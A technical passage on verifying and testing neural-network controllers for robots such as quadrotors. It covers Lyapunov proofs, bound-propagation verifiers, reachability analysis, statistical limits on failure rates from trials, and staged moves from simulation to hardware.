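Eschmann and colleagues fitted a probe to predict the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from RAPTOR's 16 memory values. The policy never receives this ratio and was not trained to compute it. They flew 100 new simulated runs with each of the 1,000 training drones, fitted the probe on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The mean squared error was 0.047 and the R² was 0.949.

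R² is the share of the variation that the probe explains, which equals 1 minus the ratio of mean squared error to variance. These figures imply a variance of about 0.92. On drones whose ratios run from 1.5 to 5, the probe's typical error is 0.22, compared with 0.96 for always guessing the average ratio. The estimate also improves during a run, as it should if the policy is learning about its drone from experience.

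The probe shows that the memory contains the information, but not that the policy uses it, since the memory is built from past measurements and commands that already contain clues about the motors. Fitting the same probe to an untrained network of the same size would show how much of the R² comes from those clues alone. To test whether the policy uses the information, an engineer can shift the memory along w during a simulated hover until the probe reads 4 instead of 2. If the policy relies on the estimate, it should lower its motor commands, as if the motors had become stronger.

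A good probe also doesn't show that the policy uses the information safely. The high R² came from runs without the velocity delay that makes RAPTOR bob. Repeating the probe with the delay added would show whether the estimate goes wrong or the policy mishandles a correct one. Eschmann and colleagues conclude that the policy relies too heavily on velocity. They suggest adding more noise to that measurement in training and also giving the policy accelerometer readings. Some knowledge of the mechanism led them to this specific fix, which they would not have found from a log of the bobbing alone.

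### Limiting what the network can do

Instead of inspecting a network after training, a designer can restrict it beforehand so that the margins no longer depend on the weights. One way is to leave a conventional law in charge and cap the network's contribution. If controller A computes the main command and a network adds a correction c, the error follows

de/dt = −2e + c

With c capped at 4 cm per second, the error always shrinks when it is above 2 cm, whatever the network computes. Controller C is A with a faulty correction of 3e added beyond 5 cm, so at 6 cm the correction is 18 cm per second. The cap would cut that to 4 cm per second, and the error would shrink at 12 − 4 = 8 cm per second. Neural-Fly has a related structure, in which the network only estimates a force inside a conventional controller.

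A designer can also bound the network's sensitivity. If the correction is zero at zero error and never exceeds L times the error, with L below 2, the error shrinks to zero. To keep L below 2, the designer builds each layer so that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Three layers with a multiple of 1.2 give L = 1.2³ ≈ 1.7.

Both restrictions also limit useful corrections. A drone in a strong wind may need more force than the cap allows, and the engineer must then choose between a wider cap and a narrower operating range. The guarantee depends on the conventional control law, so if that law is unstable on the real plant, capping the network's output doesn't help.

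### Lyapunov proofs

If the network is the whole controller, the engineer needs another way to cover every state. A Lyapunov function V assigns an energy-like number to each state. It proves that the error returns to zero if, throughout some region around zero,

- V(0) = 0
- V(e) > 0 for every other e
- dV/dt < 0 for every other e, as the closed loop moves

V can then only fall, so if a run starts with V below some level c, V stays below c, provided that all states with V below c lie inside the region.

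For the three controllers, V = e² is a natural candidate. It meets the first two conditions, and the chain rule gives

dV/dt = 2e · de/dt = 2(1 − k)·e²

For controller A, the derivative of the Lyapunov function V is −4e², which is negative for every nonzero error, so the error converges to zero from every starting point. For controller C, the derivative is −4e² when the error is within 5 cm and +2e² beyond that. V therefore proves that C is stable only within 5 cm, which is its region of attraction.

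The failure of one candidate Lyapunov function does not usually prove instability, because another function may succeed where e² fails. But no function can succeed for controller C beyond 5 cm, because the error grows there, and a single diverging run rules out every candidate.

Adding a disturbance d changes the target. For A, and for C inside 5 cm,

dV/dt = 2e·(−2e + d)

If d never exceeds 4 cm per second, this is negative whenever the error is above 2 cm, which confirms the earlier limit. For C, the proof covers only initial errors below 5 cm, and it no longer holds once the disturbance reaches 10 cm per second.

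With several state variables, the guaranteed region is easy to overstate. Verification software usually checks a box, such as all angles within 20° and all speeds within 20° per second. An arm that is at the angle limit and still moving outwards leaves the box at once, even if V is falling. The guarantee therefore covers only a set of the form V < c that fits inside the box. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, find a suitable c by computing the smallest value of V in the ring of states outside the box that the system could reach in one step. A run that starts inside the box with V below that value can never enter the ring.

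### Bounding a network over a whole region

Sampling cannot establish that V falls everywhere, because infinitely many states lie between the samples. Bound propagation covers a whole set of states in one calculation by working with ranges. For controller A, the error e changes at a rate of e − 3e. When e is between 1 and 5 cm, the first term lies between 1 and 5 and the second between 3 and 15, so the calculated rate lies between 1 − 15 = −14 and 5 − 3 = 2. This range contains the true range of −10 to −2, but it also includes positive values, so it doesn't prove that the error shrinks.

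Branch-and-bound fixes this by splitting the range and computing a bound for each piece. For errors from 3 to 5 cm, the upper bound is 5 − 9 = −4, which is negative, as the proof requires. From 1 to 3 cm it is 3 − 3 = 0, so that piece must be split again. The pieces from 1 to 2 cm and from 2 to 3 cm give −1 and −3, which completes the proof. For controller C, no piece that reaches beyond 5 cm passes, and the search soon finds a state where the error grows.

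A piece from a to b passes only if b is less than 3a, so no finite number of splits can cover the range down to zero. This is one reason practical proofs leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. Yarbrough and colleagues exclude a millionth of a unit in each variable, while the other tools they tested exclude between a ten-thousandth and about a tenth.

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN computes tighter bounds than plain ranges give. Li, Zhong and colleagues explain that it bounds each operation with straight lines, which accounts for both terms in e − 3e depending on the same e. The bounds are therefore exact for linear operations, and the looseness comes from nonlinear ones. For example, a ReLU whose input x lies between −1 and 3 has the upper line 0.75·(x + 1), which is 0.75 too high at x = 0. Splitting the input range at zero removes this gap because the ReLU is linear on each side.

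The same tool can check the condition V(next state) − V(present state) < 0 by bounding the controller, plant model and Lyapunov function together in one calculation. It first searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then computes bounds in a single pass. If neither settles the question, it splits the problem and processes tens of thousands of pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. The result is "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Unknown" usually means that time ran out, so it is not evidence of a fault.

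A proof is only as reliable as the software that produced it, so open comparisons of verification tools are useful. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that alpha-beta-CROWN came first among 13 tools in the annual contest in July 2026, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, which discouraged guessing. They also point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while networks run with rounded numbers. In borderline cases, two programs running the same network can disagree about whether a counterexample is valid. A proof for a robot's controller should therefore leave a margin larger than the onboard processor's rounding error.

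### Training against counterexamples

A neural network controller has no obvious Lyapunov function, so researchers usually train a second network, V, to serve as one. In counterexample-guided training, they train V on sampled states and pass it to a verifier. If the verifier finds states where V does not decrease, they add those states to the training data and repeat. The loop ends when the verifier shows that no counterexample remains, which proves stability.

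Hyperlyve uses the fact that V, a ReLU network, is linear within each of its regions, so its slope there is constant and only the plant and controller remain nonlinear. It also reports a counterexample from every faulty region instead of stopping at the first. In an early round on one three-variable system, Hyperlyve, alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck all found a first counterexample within about two seconds, and Hyperlyve had found 221 after 12 seconds. In a late round on a robot arm, Hyperlyve found the only remaining faulty region in 13 seconds. Alpha-beta-CROWN took 53 minutes, and Vibecheck had not found it after an hour.

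Ledesma Martin and Pauli train the controller in the same loop. Starting from random weights often fails, so they first train the controller to imitate a conventional linear controller designed for the same plant, then train V alone, and then train the two together. They compared network-based functions with a plain quadratic one, which resembles e² with several variables. On a pendulum, the best network certified an average region about 2.5 times as large as the quadratic function did, but on a vehicle following a circle, the quadratic function's region was 2.3 times as large as the best network's. The quadratic function is worth trying first because it is simpler and sometimes certifies a larger region.

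Published results from 2026 involve small systems:

| System | State variables | Controller | Lyapunov function | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 2 layers of 6 units | 2 layers of 8 units | 11 s |
| Two-link arm | 4 | 4 layers of 64 units | 3 layers of 14 units | 3,194 s |
| Epidemic model | 10 | None | 3 layers of 8 units | 77 s |
| Pendulum, controller trained too | 2 | 177 parameters | Quadratic, or 321–342 parameters | 159–359 s |
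| Vehicle on a circle, controller trained too | 2 | 177 parameters | Quadratic, or 321–342 parameters | 73–156 s |

The first three rows are results from Yarbrough and colleagues, for systems that had either no controller or one that was already fixed. The last two are from Ledesma Martin and Pauli, and the range covers their different kinds of Lyapunov function. Their pendulum is easy to control because its motor can produce eight times the largest torque that gravity exerts on the pendulum.

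The number of state variables alone doesn't determine the time. The ten-variable epidemic model took 77 seconds, while the four-variable arm, with more complicated dynamics and a much larger controller, took 53 minutes. The arm's box extends only 22.5° on either side of the target. Yarbrough and colleagues describe the whole box as certified, but their tests do not check whether a run leaves it, so a cautious reader would count as certified only the largest set V < c that fits inside the box.

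Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function V is co-NP-complete, both for the condition that V is positive and for the condition that it decreases. A single bad state is enough to show that a condition fails, but no short proof that a condition holds is known that works in general, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Deciding whether a quadratic expression stays negative throughout even a single polyhedral region is just as hard.

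The work also grows with the number of regions. Under assumptions about random networks, that number grows roughly as mᵖ/p!, where m is the number of units and p the number of inputs. For 64 units, that is about 2,000 regions with two inputs, 700,000 with four and 10 trillion with twelve. Faster computers will help with the arm, but for a complete drone, engineers need to split the problem into smaller parts or accept a weaker guarantee.

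### Reachability

Reachability analysis gives a guarantee that covers a limited period and needs no Lyapunov function. It starts from a set of states, computes a set that contains every possible next state, then repeats the step from that set. If none of these sets touches a forbidden region, no run from the starting set can enter that region within that period.

For controller A, with steps of 0.1 seconds and disturbances of up to 4 cm per second, an error of at most E is at most 0.8·E + 0.4 cm one step later. Starting from 6 cm, the bound falls to 5.2 cm, then 4.6 cm, and reaches 2.4 cm after one second. Under controller C, an error that starts at 6 cm can grow to 7.0 cm, then 8.1 cm, and reach 22 cm after one second. If an obstacle stands 10 cm from the path, the calculation shows that A is safe and C is dangerous, without any search for a bad disturbance.

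The computed sets of states usually have to be larger than the true ones, and the excess can accumulate from step to step. If the analysis keeps only a separate range for each variable, it also loses the relations between them, for example that the drones furthest to the left are also the fastest. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) therefore stress that an inconclusive result doesn't mean the system is unsafe. Their program, CLIPPER, preserves these relations across time steps where necessary and can split the set of states at an intermediate time as well as at the start.

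CLIPPER solved ten of 12 standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables, taking 0.1 to 865 seconds on each, while the best of five rival tools solved eight. CLIPPER proved the requirement in six of the ten. In the other four, the requirement was false and CLIPPER only computed the reachable sets. The largest systems with a proof had six variables, including a spacecraft-style attitude controller that took 3.5 seconds. A 12-variable aircraft model took 14.6 seconds, but its requirement was one of the four that were false. No tool solved the 12-variable quadrotor over 50 time steps, the problem closest to a real drone.

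These proofs also apply to a simplified version of each plant. Akinwande and colleagues replaced continuous motion with discrete steps and assumed that the rate of change stays constant during each step. A real robot keeps accelerating during that time, so the engineer has to account for the difference.

In *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) train a controller and a function V such that V decreases whenever the tracking error is outside a fixed set, for every planned motion and every disturbance within stated limits. An error that starts inside this set therefore never leaves it. The guarantee covers a class of planned motions instead of one path, and a planner can widen every obstacle by the same amount to allow for this error.

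Their largest example is a ten-variable quadrotor model, with planned speeds of up to 0.5 m/s on each axis and a wind that shifts the drone by up to 0.1 m/s. In simulation, the errors stayed inside the computed bound. But the paper does not report that the solver finished its check for the quadrotor, and the training procedure returns a controller even if it runs out of rounds without a proof. Until that check succeeds, the quadrotor's bound is an estimate that has been tested well in simulation.

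### Model error on the real robot

Every proof in this section concerns a set of equations and a stated set of disturbances. Suppose the real plant follows dx/dt = 1.2x + u instead of dx/dt = x + u. With controller A, the error then follows

de/dt = −1.8e + 0.2r

On a path that stays within 20 cm of zero, the last term acts like a disturbance of up to 4 cm per second, even in still air. A real disturbance of 4 cm per second raises the total to as much as 8 cm per second, so the error can reach 8/1.8 = 4.4 cm. The proof's 2 cm bound is still correct for the modelled plant, but it doesn't hold for this one.

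A stability proof can also leave out a physical effect entirely. Kunapuli and colleagues trained a policy with ideal motors, and its tracking error was five times as high on motors with realistic lag and limits. A stability proof that assumed ideal motors would not have revealed this increase.

The engineer has to bound the model error separately, by testing the robot. At each moment of a test run, the engineer subtracts the model's predicted rate of change from the rate measured by the sensors. The engineer then adds the largest difference, with an allowance for sensor error, to the disturbance set and repeats the proof with the verifier. The runs have to cover the operating range because the error may be larger on fast paths than on slow ones. Judging how far to trust the observed maximum requires statistics.

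In this example, the difference is 0.2x. At the largest x, 24.4 cm, it is 4.9 cm per second. This raises the total disturbance to 8.9 cm per second and the guaranteed error to 4.4 cm, which agrees with the direct calculation. Controller C still has a certificate at that disturbance, but only for starts inside 5 cm, and another 1.1 cm per second of model error would remove it.

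## How many trials are needed and what they support

The largest model error in a set of test flights is rarely the largest that will ever occur. An engineer who uses that maximum in a stability proof needs to know how often later flights will exceed it, and the same question arises for crashes and tracking errors. If the trials are independent, engineers can calculate statistical limits on these frequencies without any knowledge of the network or the plant.

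### What counts as one trial

An independent trial is a run with freshly drawn random values for the reference, starting state, robot properties and disturbances, all within the operating range. For the example quadrotor, software could draw a path, lap time, starting offset, payload, battery level and wind speed before each flight. The operating range only sets limits on these quantities, so the engineer must also choose how often each value is drawn. A hundred flights in mostly calm air estimate a different failure rate from the same number spread evenly over all permitted winds.

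Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) explain in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* that trials are not independent if one run influences the next or if conditions drift during the test. For example, the light may fade for a robot that relies on cameras, or a drone's motors may heat up from flight to flight. Vincent and colleagues advise writing down the sampling rule and the number of runs beforehand, because the usual confidence limits fail if the engineer keeps testing until the results look good.

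Each trial yields one result, such as success or failure, or the flight's peak error. The 6,000 samples logged in a one-minute flight count as one trial.

### Limits on the failure rate

If a controller succeeds with probability p, it succeeds in all of n independent trials with probability pⁿ. A two-sided 95% interval rules out every p for which a perfect result would have a chance below 2.5%. For 20 trials the boundary is

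p²⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.832

Twenty successes in 20 trials therefore show only that the success rate is at least 83.2%, so the controller could still crash on one flight in six. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) also give the 83.2% figure in *Physical AI*.

For safety, usually only the upper limit on failures matters, so the engineer can put the whole 5% on that side. With no failures in n trials, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n:

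| Trials, none failed | Upper 95% limit on failure probability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A failure rate limit of 0.3% per flight may still be too high, because a drone that makes 100 such flights a day could fail about twice a week.

When some trials fail, the limit is the highest failure probability that would still give a 5% chance of seeing no more failures than were observed. With 20 trials, the limit is 13.9% if none fail and 21.6% if one fails. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) prove in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* that this limit holds at the stated confidence however complex the robot is. Here, 95% confidence means that if many teams tested controllers this way, at most one team in 20 would get a limit below its controller's true failure rate.

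Published tests are often too small for the conclusions drawn from them. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a success rate measured in 10 trials is uncertain by about ±30 percentage points near 50% success and ±19 points near 90%. With 100 trials, these shrink to ±10 and ±6 points. An uncertainty of ±5 points takes about 380 trials, according to *PhAIL* (2026), while robot-learning studies typically run 10 to 20.

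### Limits on the tracking error

Success and failure discard information about how close each flight came to the limit. A similar argument works directly on the error, whatever its distribution. Let q be the 95th percentile of the peak error, the value that 95% of flights stay below. The chance that every one of n independent flights stays below q is 0.95ⁿ, and

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

With more than 95% confidence, the largest peak error among 59 flights is an upper limit on the 95th percentile, q. If that largest error is 7.2 cm, the engineer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of flights from the same distribution have a peak error of no more than 7.2 cm. An upper limit on the 99th percentile takes 299 flights at the same confidence, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. In general, n must be at least ln δ / ln τ, where τ is the percentile as a fraction and δ is the accepted chance that the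 limit is too low.

The same rule applies to model error. If the disturbance set includes the largest model error from 59 independent flights, we can be 95% confident that the stability proof covers at least 95% of flights.

One faulty camera reading can distort the maximum error. An engineer can ignore the worst flight and use the second-largest error instead, but this requires 93 flights, and the engineer has to make this choice before the test.

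Bounding the average error also requires a known cap on how large the error can get. Suppose that one flight in 10,000 ends with the drone 1 km away. Those flights add 10 cm to the average, but a test of 59 flights would almost certainly include none of them. Vincent and colleagues therefore require a cap in their 2023 study to bound the average, or the average over the worst few per cent of runs. A net around the test area provides one. The percentile rule doesn't need a cap because it doesn't measure how bad the worst 5% of flights are, which is also its main weakness.

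An engineer can also bound the whole error distribution at once, which allows the pass limit to be chosen after seeing the data. A standard form of this bound, which the 2024 study by Vincent and colleagues tightens slightly, subtracts √(ln 20 / (2n)) from the observed pass rate, or 17 percentage points for 50 flights. If 45 of the 50 stay within 8 cm, then at least 73% of all flights do, at 95% confidence. If the engineer had fixed the 8 cm limit beforehand, the binomial method would have given about 80%.

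### What repeated laps are worth

Suppose a drone flies five laps on each of ten trajectories. The 50 laps would count as 50 trials only if laps of the same trajectory resembled each other no more than laps of different ones. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two laps on the same trajectory. For estimating an average, m trajectories of k laps are worth

m·k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

independent trials. With ρ = 0.8, that is 50 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 12. Flying the same ten trajectories forever would raise the value only to 10/0.8 = 12.5, whereas one lap on each of 50 random trajectories takes the same flying time and is worth 50.

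When setting a limit on the failure rate, it is safer to count each trajectory as one trial, which fails if any of its laps fails. Ten trajectories without a failure give a lower limit of 69% on the success rate, using the two-sided interval. Treating their 50 laps as independent successes would raise that limit to 93%, but the data would not support the increase.

Gao and colleagues point out that trials are also correlated when they share a set-up. Fifty flights on one day may share a sensor calibration and a room temperature. If they all use one drone, they can't show how the failure rate varies across the fleet.

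### Comparing two controllers

Separating two similar controllers usually takes more trials than showing that one of them is acceptable. To detect a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each controller needs about

n = (1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

trials, where p̄ is the average of the two rates. For 60% and 70%, n is 356, the figure that Gao and colleagues give. With 20 trials each, the expected result is 12 successes against 14. Two equally good controllers with a 65% success rate would differ by at least that much in about 60% of such tests.

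Small tests can still reveal large differences. In the humanoid study that gave each policy 20 attempts per terrain, one policy succeeded 17 times on stairs and the other 9. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 2% of the time. On grass the counts were 19 and 16, and a gap at least that large would appear about a third of the time.

Comparing two controllers takes fewer trials if the trials are matched. Each controller flies the same reference from the same start under the same conditions, and McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which one succeeds and the other fails. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives 57 as the number of pairs needed to detect a 20-point difference in success rate. The standard formula gives that number if the controllers disagree in 30% of pairs, and 96 if they disagree in 50%. Detecting a small difference takes many trials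 even with pairing, and *PhAIL* estimates 600 to 1,500 pairs for a 5-point difference.

In hardware tests, the engineer can start both controllers from matching conditions and switch between them in random order, so that worn propellers or a drifting calibration affect both equally. An operator who doesn't know which controller is flying cannot favour one when placing the robot or judging a doubtful run.

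### Stopping early

If one controller is clearly better, running all 356 trials wastes time. But an engineer who applies an ordinary 5% significance test after every trial, and stops at the first significant result, will declare a winner between equally good controllers far more than 5% of the time. Sequential tests correct for the repeated testing, so the engineer can stop early without exceeding the 5% error rate.

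Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed one that works like a bet against the new controller being no better. The evidence X starts at 1. After each pair of trials, in which the old and new controllers score r₀ and r₁ on a scale from 0 to 1, the engineer updates it:

X ← X · (1 + ξ·(r₁ − r₀))

The stake ξ lies between 0 and 1 and must be set before the next pair is observed. If the new controller is no better, X does not grow on average, whatever the stakes. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of X ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The engineer can therefore check X after every pair and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

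With a fixed stake of 0.5 and scores of 0 or 1, every win for the new controller multiplies X by 1.5, every loss halves it, and ties leave it unchanged. Eight wins without a loss bring X to 25.6 and end the test, while one loss raises the number of wins needed to ten.

Snyder and colleagues applied the sequential test to recorded hardware trials of two robot-arm policies on five tasks, with 50 trials per policy on each task, or 500 in all. The test would have needed 388 trials with success or failure as the score, and 286 with partial credit for completed steps. On one task, it found no difference between the policies with either score, even after all the trials for that task.

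Tracking controllers suit graded scores because each flight already produces an error, although completion still needs its own comparison.

Small differences between policies are hard to detect even with sequential testing. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a nearly optimal sequential test for success-or-failure results. In one of its hardware comparisons, on the task of putting a carrot on a plate, the two policies were so close that the one with the higher success rate sometimes changed as trials accumulated. When the maximum number of trials is small, even this test usually misses gaps below 20 percentage points.

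### Choosing among many controllers

Training often produces many versions of a network, and the best test result among them is usually partly luck. In 2023, Vincent and colleagues illustrated this with 100 identical policies, each tested on fresh runs. Each policy gets its own 95% limit, and the engineer picks the policy with the lowest limit. In the worst case, that limit is valid only if all 100 are, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

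The Šidák correction restores the overall confidence by making each limit stricter. For m candidates, the permitted chance of error per candidate falls from δ to

1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)

With ten candidates and δ = 0.05, the error probability allowed for each candidate is 0.51%. Bounding the 95th percentile then takes 103 flights per candidate instead of 59, or 1,030 in total. It often takes fewer flights to choose a candidate by any convenient method and then test only that one on 59 new flights. The limit needs no correction in that case because the new flights played no part in the choice.

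Comparing four controllers in pairs takes six tests. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false winner can be as high as 30%. The Bonferroni correction, which Snyder and colleagues use for this case, divides the 5% among the tests.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction runs a predictor on cases with known outcomes, records the errors, and uses a high percentile of them as the margin for later predictions (Wan, Yue and colleagues, *No Free Checker*, 2026). For a controller, the errors can be the scores of completed runs. If the next run comes from the same distribution as n earlier ones, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1, so the chance that it is worse than all the others is at most 1/(n + 1).

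In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) applied this argument to networks that steer a simulated car past obstacles to a target. They drew the starting states and disturbances evenly from fixed ranges. In each of three cases, all 1,000 runs succeeded, which gives a 99.9% guarantee for the next run.

The binomial method gives a success rate of at least 99.7% for the same data. The two figures differ because the conformal guarantee is an average over all possible sets of 1,000 runs, including sets with failures, where the worst score would have been higher. It may not hold for a particular set without failures. If the true failure rate were 0.2%, 1,000 runs would still produce no failures 13.5% of the time, and the next run would then have twice the risk given by the conformal guarantee. For a decision about thousands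 of later runs, 99.7% is the safer figure.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

The methods so far need trials that played no part in training. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") can use the training runs themselves, with a penalty for how closely the controller has adapted to them. They apply to a policy drawn at random from a distribution. The engineer fixes a distribution P₀ before training, and training changes it to P. A common form of the bound is

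C ≤ Ĉ + √((KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

Here Ĉ is the average cost in the N training environments, C is the average cost in new ones, and KL measures how far training moved the distribution. The cost must lie between 0 and 1, and the training environments must be drawn independently from the distribution of environments the robot will meet in use. With 1,000 environments and δ = 0.05, a KL of 10 puts the bound 0.09 above the training cost. A KL of 1,000, which a large network can easily reach, puts it 0.71 above, which makes the bound nearly useless.

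Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, trained obstacle-avoidance policies for a small drone in 1,000 simulated environments and obtained a guaranteed average success rate of 88.6% in new ones. The physical drone then succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This result agrees with the guarantee but hardly tests it, because it is compatible with any success rate from about 68% to 99%.

### Combining simulated and real trials

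Simulated trials are cheap but biased, and real trials are expensive but measure the right thing. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine them by running some cases in both settings. In the simplest version of their method,

estimate = average of (real − simulated) over the pairs + average simulated score over further cases

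Suppose a drone succeeds in 85% of 60 real flights and in 92% of simulated copies of those flights, so the simulator overestimates the success rate by 7 points. If the drone succeeds in 94% of 700 further simulated flights, subtracting those 7 points gives an estimate of 87% for the real drone. The real flights must be a random selection, since the simulator's bias may differ between easy and difficult flights.

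How much the simulator helps depends on how well it predicts which cases go well on the real robot. If real and simulated scores have equal variance and correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ) times that of the real scores alone, which is a reduction only if ρ is above 0.5. Running more simulations can't remove the uncertainty about the simulator's bias, because that uncertainty depends on the number of paired real and simulated trials.

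Badithela and colleagues tested the method on robot arms that pick up toy kitchen objects. For a policy whose simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, adding 700 simulated objects to 60 real ones narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, on a score from 0 to 1. This took over 25% fewer real trials than getting the same width from hardware alone. The reduction was over 20% at a correlation of 0.59, and there was none at −0.05. The researchers had already tried to raise the correlation by using the same random seeds in simulation and on hardware, and by averaging 20 slightly different simulated starts for each real one.

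Tracking controllers may have higher or lower correlations than these. A simulator that omits a sensor delay, for example, may fail to predict which flights oscillate. The engineer can only roughly estimate the correlation from the pairs. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, showing that one correlation is higher than another takes several hundred pairs.

### When conditions shift

Every limit in this section holds only for the distribution of conditions that the trials sampled. Vincent and colleagues (2024) tested a robot arm that had learned to pour ice from a red cup. With no other red objects on the table, it succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, so they could state with 95% confidence that its success rate was at least 64% under those conditions. With another red object in view, the same policy succeeded in 4 of 50 trials, or 8%.

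None of these limits covers disturbances chosen by an adversary. A thousand random pushes without a fall put the simulated legged robot's failure rate below about 0.3%, but only for pushes drawn at random, and the learned adversary did not choose its pushes that way. Random disturbances can also leave out much simpler sequences. If a simulator picks a new random wind at every step, the gusts largely cancel out, and a steady wind at the permitted maximum almost never occurs.

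If a shift raises the probability of exceeding any given error by at most α, an engineer can allow for it by adding α to the failure limit. With α = 2 percentage points, 1,000 clean trials support a limit of 2.3% instead of 0.3%, and further trials would barely lower it. For tracking error with the same α, the 2023 results of Vincent and colleagues show that the engineer must bound the 97th percentile of the tested distribution to cover the 95th after the shift, which takes 99 flights. With only 59, the confidence drops from 95% to 83%. With α = 5 points, the engineer would have to bound the 100th percentile, which no number of flights can do.

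Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that α is difficult to choose. Records of use can sometimes supply it. If 2% of flights take place in stronger wind than the test included, and the other 98% resemble the test, then α is at most 2 percentage points, even if every flight in strong wind fails. Majumdar and colleagues similarly extend their PAC-Bayes method to environments that differ from the training distribution.

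When only the mix of conditions is likely to change, testing each condition separately avoids the need for α. For example, 368 calm flights without a failure put an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate in calm air, and 72 windy flights without a failure put an upper limit of 5% on the rate in wind, with 95% confidence that both limits hold. If 80% of flights in use are windy, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%. The engineer can recalculate it for any other mix without flying again, as long as conditions within each group stay the same.

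A change that goes beyond the tested groups requires new trials. When Xu and colleagues enlarged the set of starting states by 10%, 20% and 30%, they ran 1,000 new simulations for each size instead of extending the original guarantee. Retraining the network or changing the firmware also restarts the count, because the earlier trials were run on a different closed loop.

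## Moving to the physical robot and deciding on use

The first hardware trial of a learned controller can break the robot or injure someone. Engineers therefore run safer tests first and write down an entry condition and a stop rule for each stage in advance. Without these rules, a team that is behind schedule can explain away each bad run and continue.

### Five stages before normal use

| Stage | Enter when | Stop when | Typical failures |
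|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with measured motors and delays | The simulator reproduces recorded flights it was not fitted to | A run inside the operating range fails | Reliance on ideal motors, oscillation from delay |
| Second simulator | The weights are final | Errors or failures differ from the first simulator by more than a set amount | Habits that suit only one physics engine |
| Real computer and firmware | The files and settings are those intended for use | A command differs from the training copy's, or arrives late | Wrong units, signs or scaling, slow computation |
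| Restrained or low-energy tests | The manual stop and fallback work without the network | Tilt, turn rate or motor temperature passes its limit | Vibration, thrust errors, bad position estimates |
| Gradual widening | The previous step has enough clean runs | The error exceeds its limit or grows faster than predicted | Drag, battery sag, saturated motors |

The first stage depends on measurements of the actual robot. In *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless*, Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues (2026) measured a palm-sized drone's thrust on a scale and its motor speeds in flight with an infrared sensor. To find the drone's resistance to rotation, they let it spin for about half a second before a conventional controller caught it. They then replayed in the simulator the recorded motor commands from two manoeuvres they had not used to fit the model. The simulated and real motion agreed for about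 0.2 seconds before drifting apart. A controller can work with such a short horizon because new measurements keep correcting it.

A second simulator can reveal failures that don't show up in the tracking error. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) describes a navigation policy, one layer above the low-level controller. In a second simulator, which included the PX4 flight software, the policy's velocity-tracking cost was within 13.2% of its cost in the first. Yet over 100 trajectories, the drone intruded on obstacles by up to 9.7 cm. The physical drone flew 11 of 12 legs without a collision and intruded by up to 8 cm on the remaining leg, so the second simulator had given a good idea of the margin the real drone would need.

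In the third stage, the engineer feeds the same recorded measurements to the training copy of the controller and to the copy on the robot, and compares the commands. This comparison would have caught a mistake in the robotic fish of Maloney and colleagues. Its shipped settings had a frequency ceiling of 6 Hz instead of the 4 Hz used in training, so every commanded frequency was 1.5 times the intended value. The ranges for stroke size and turning were 2.7 and 5.3 times too small. The pool tests did not reveal the mistake because the fish still reached many of its targets.

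The onboard test also measures delay. *E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports about 90 ms of communication delay when a ground computer ran the policy and less than 30 ms when the drone's own computer did. Update rate also affects tracking error. When Chen and colleagues ran their Crazyflie controller at 50 commands per second instead of 100, its mean error on the fastest figure-eight rose from 5.1 to 11.4 cm.

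For the first flights, Sun and colleagues' software uses a conventional controller to make the drone climb and hover, then hands control to the network. It returns the drone to that hover when the operator asks or when it detects a hazard. They also fly the real drone in an empty room while a computer generates camera images of virtual obstacles, so hitting one does no damage. A tether is another option, but it can hold up a drone that would otherwise fall, so a successful tethered flight is weak evidence of stability.

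Flying low reduces the energy of a crash more than flying slowly does. At 2.5 m/s, the 1 kg example drone has 3.1 joules of kinetic energy, while a fall from 2 m adds almost 20 joules.

When widening the range, the engineer should predict each result before flying. Suppose the peak error is 8 cm at 1 m/s and 12 cm at 1.5 m/s. A straight line through these points gives 16 cm at 2 m/s. If the drone instead reaches 25 cm, the engineer should find out why before going faster, even if the pass limit is 30 cm.

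### What decided transfer to a small quadrotor

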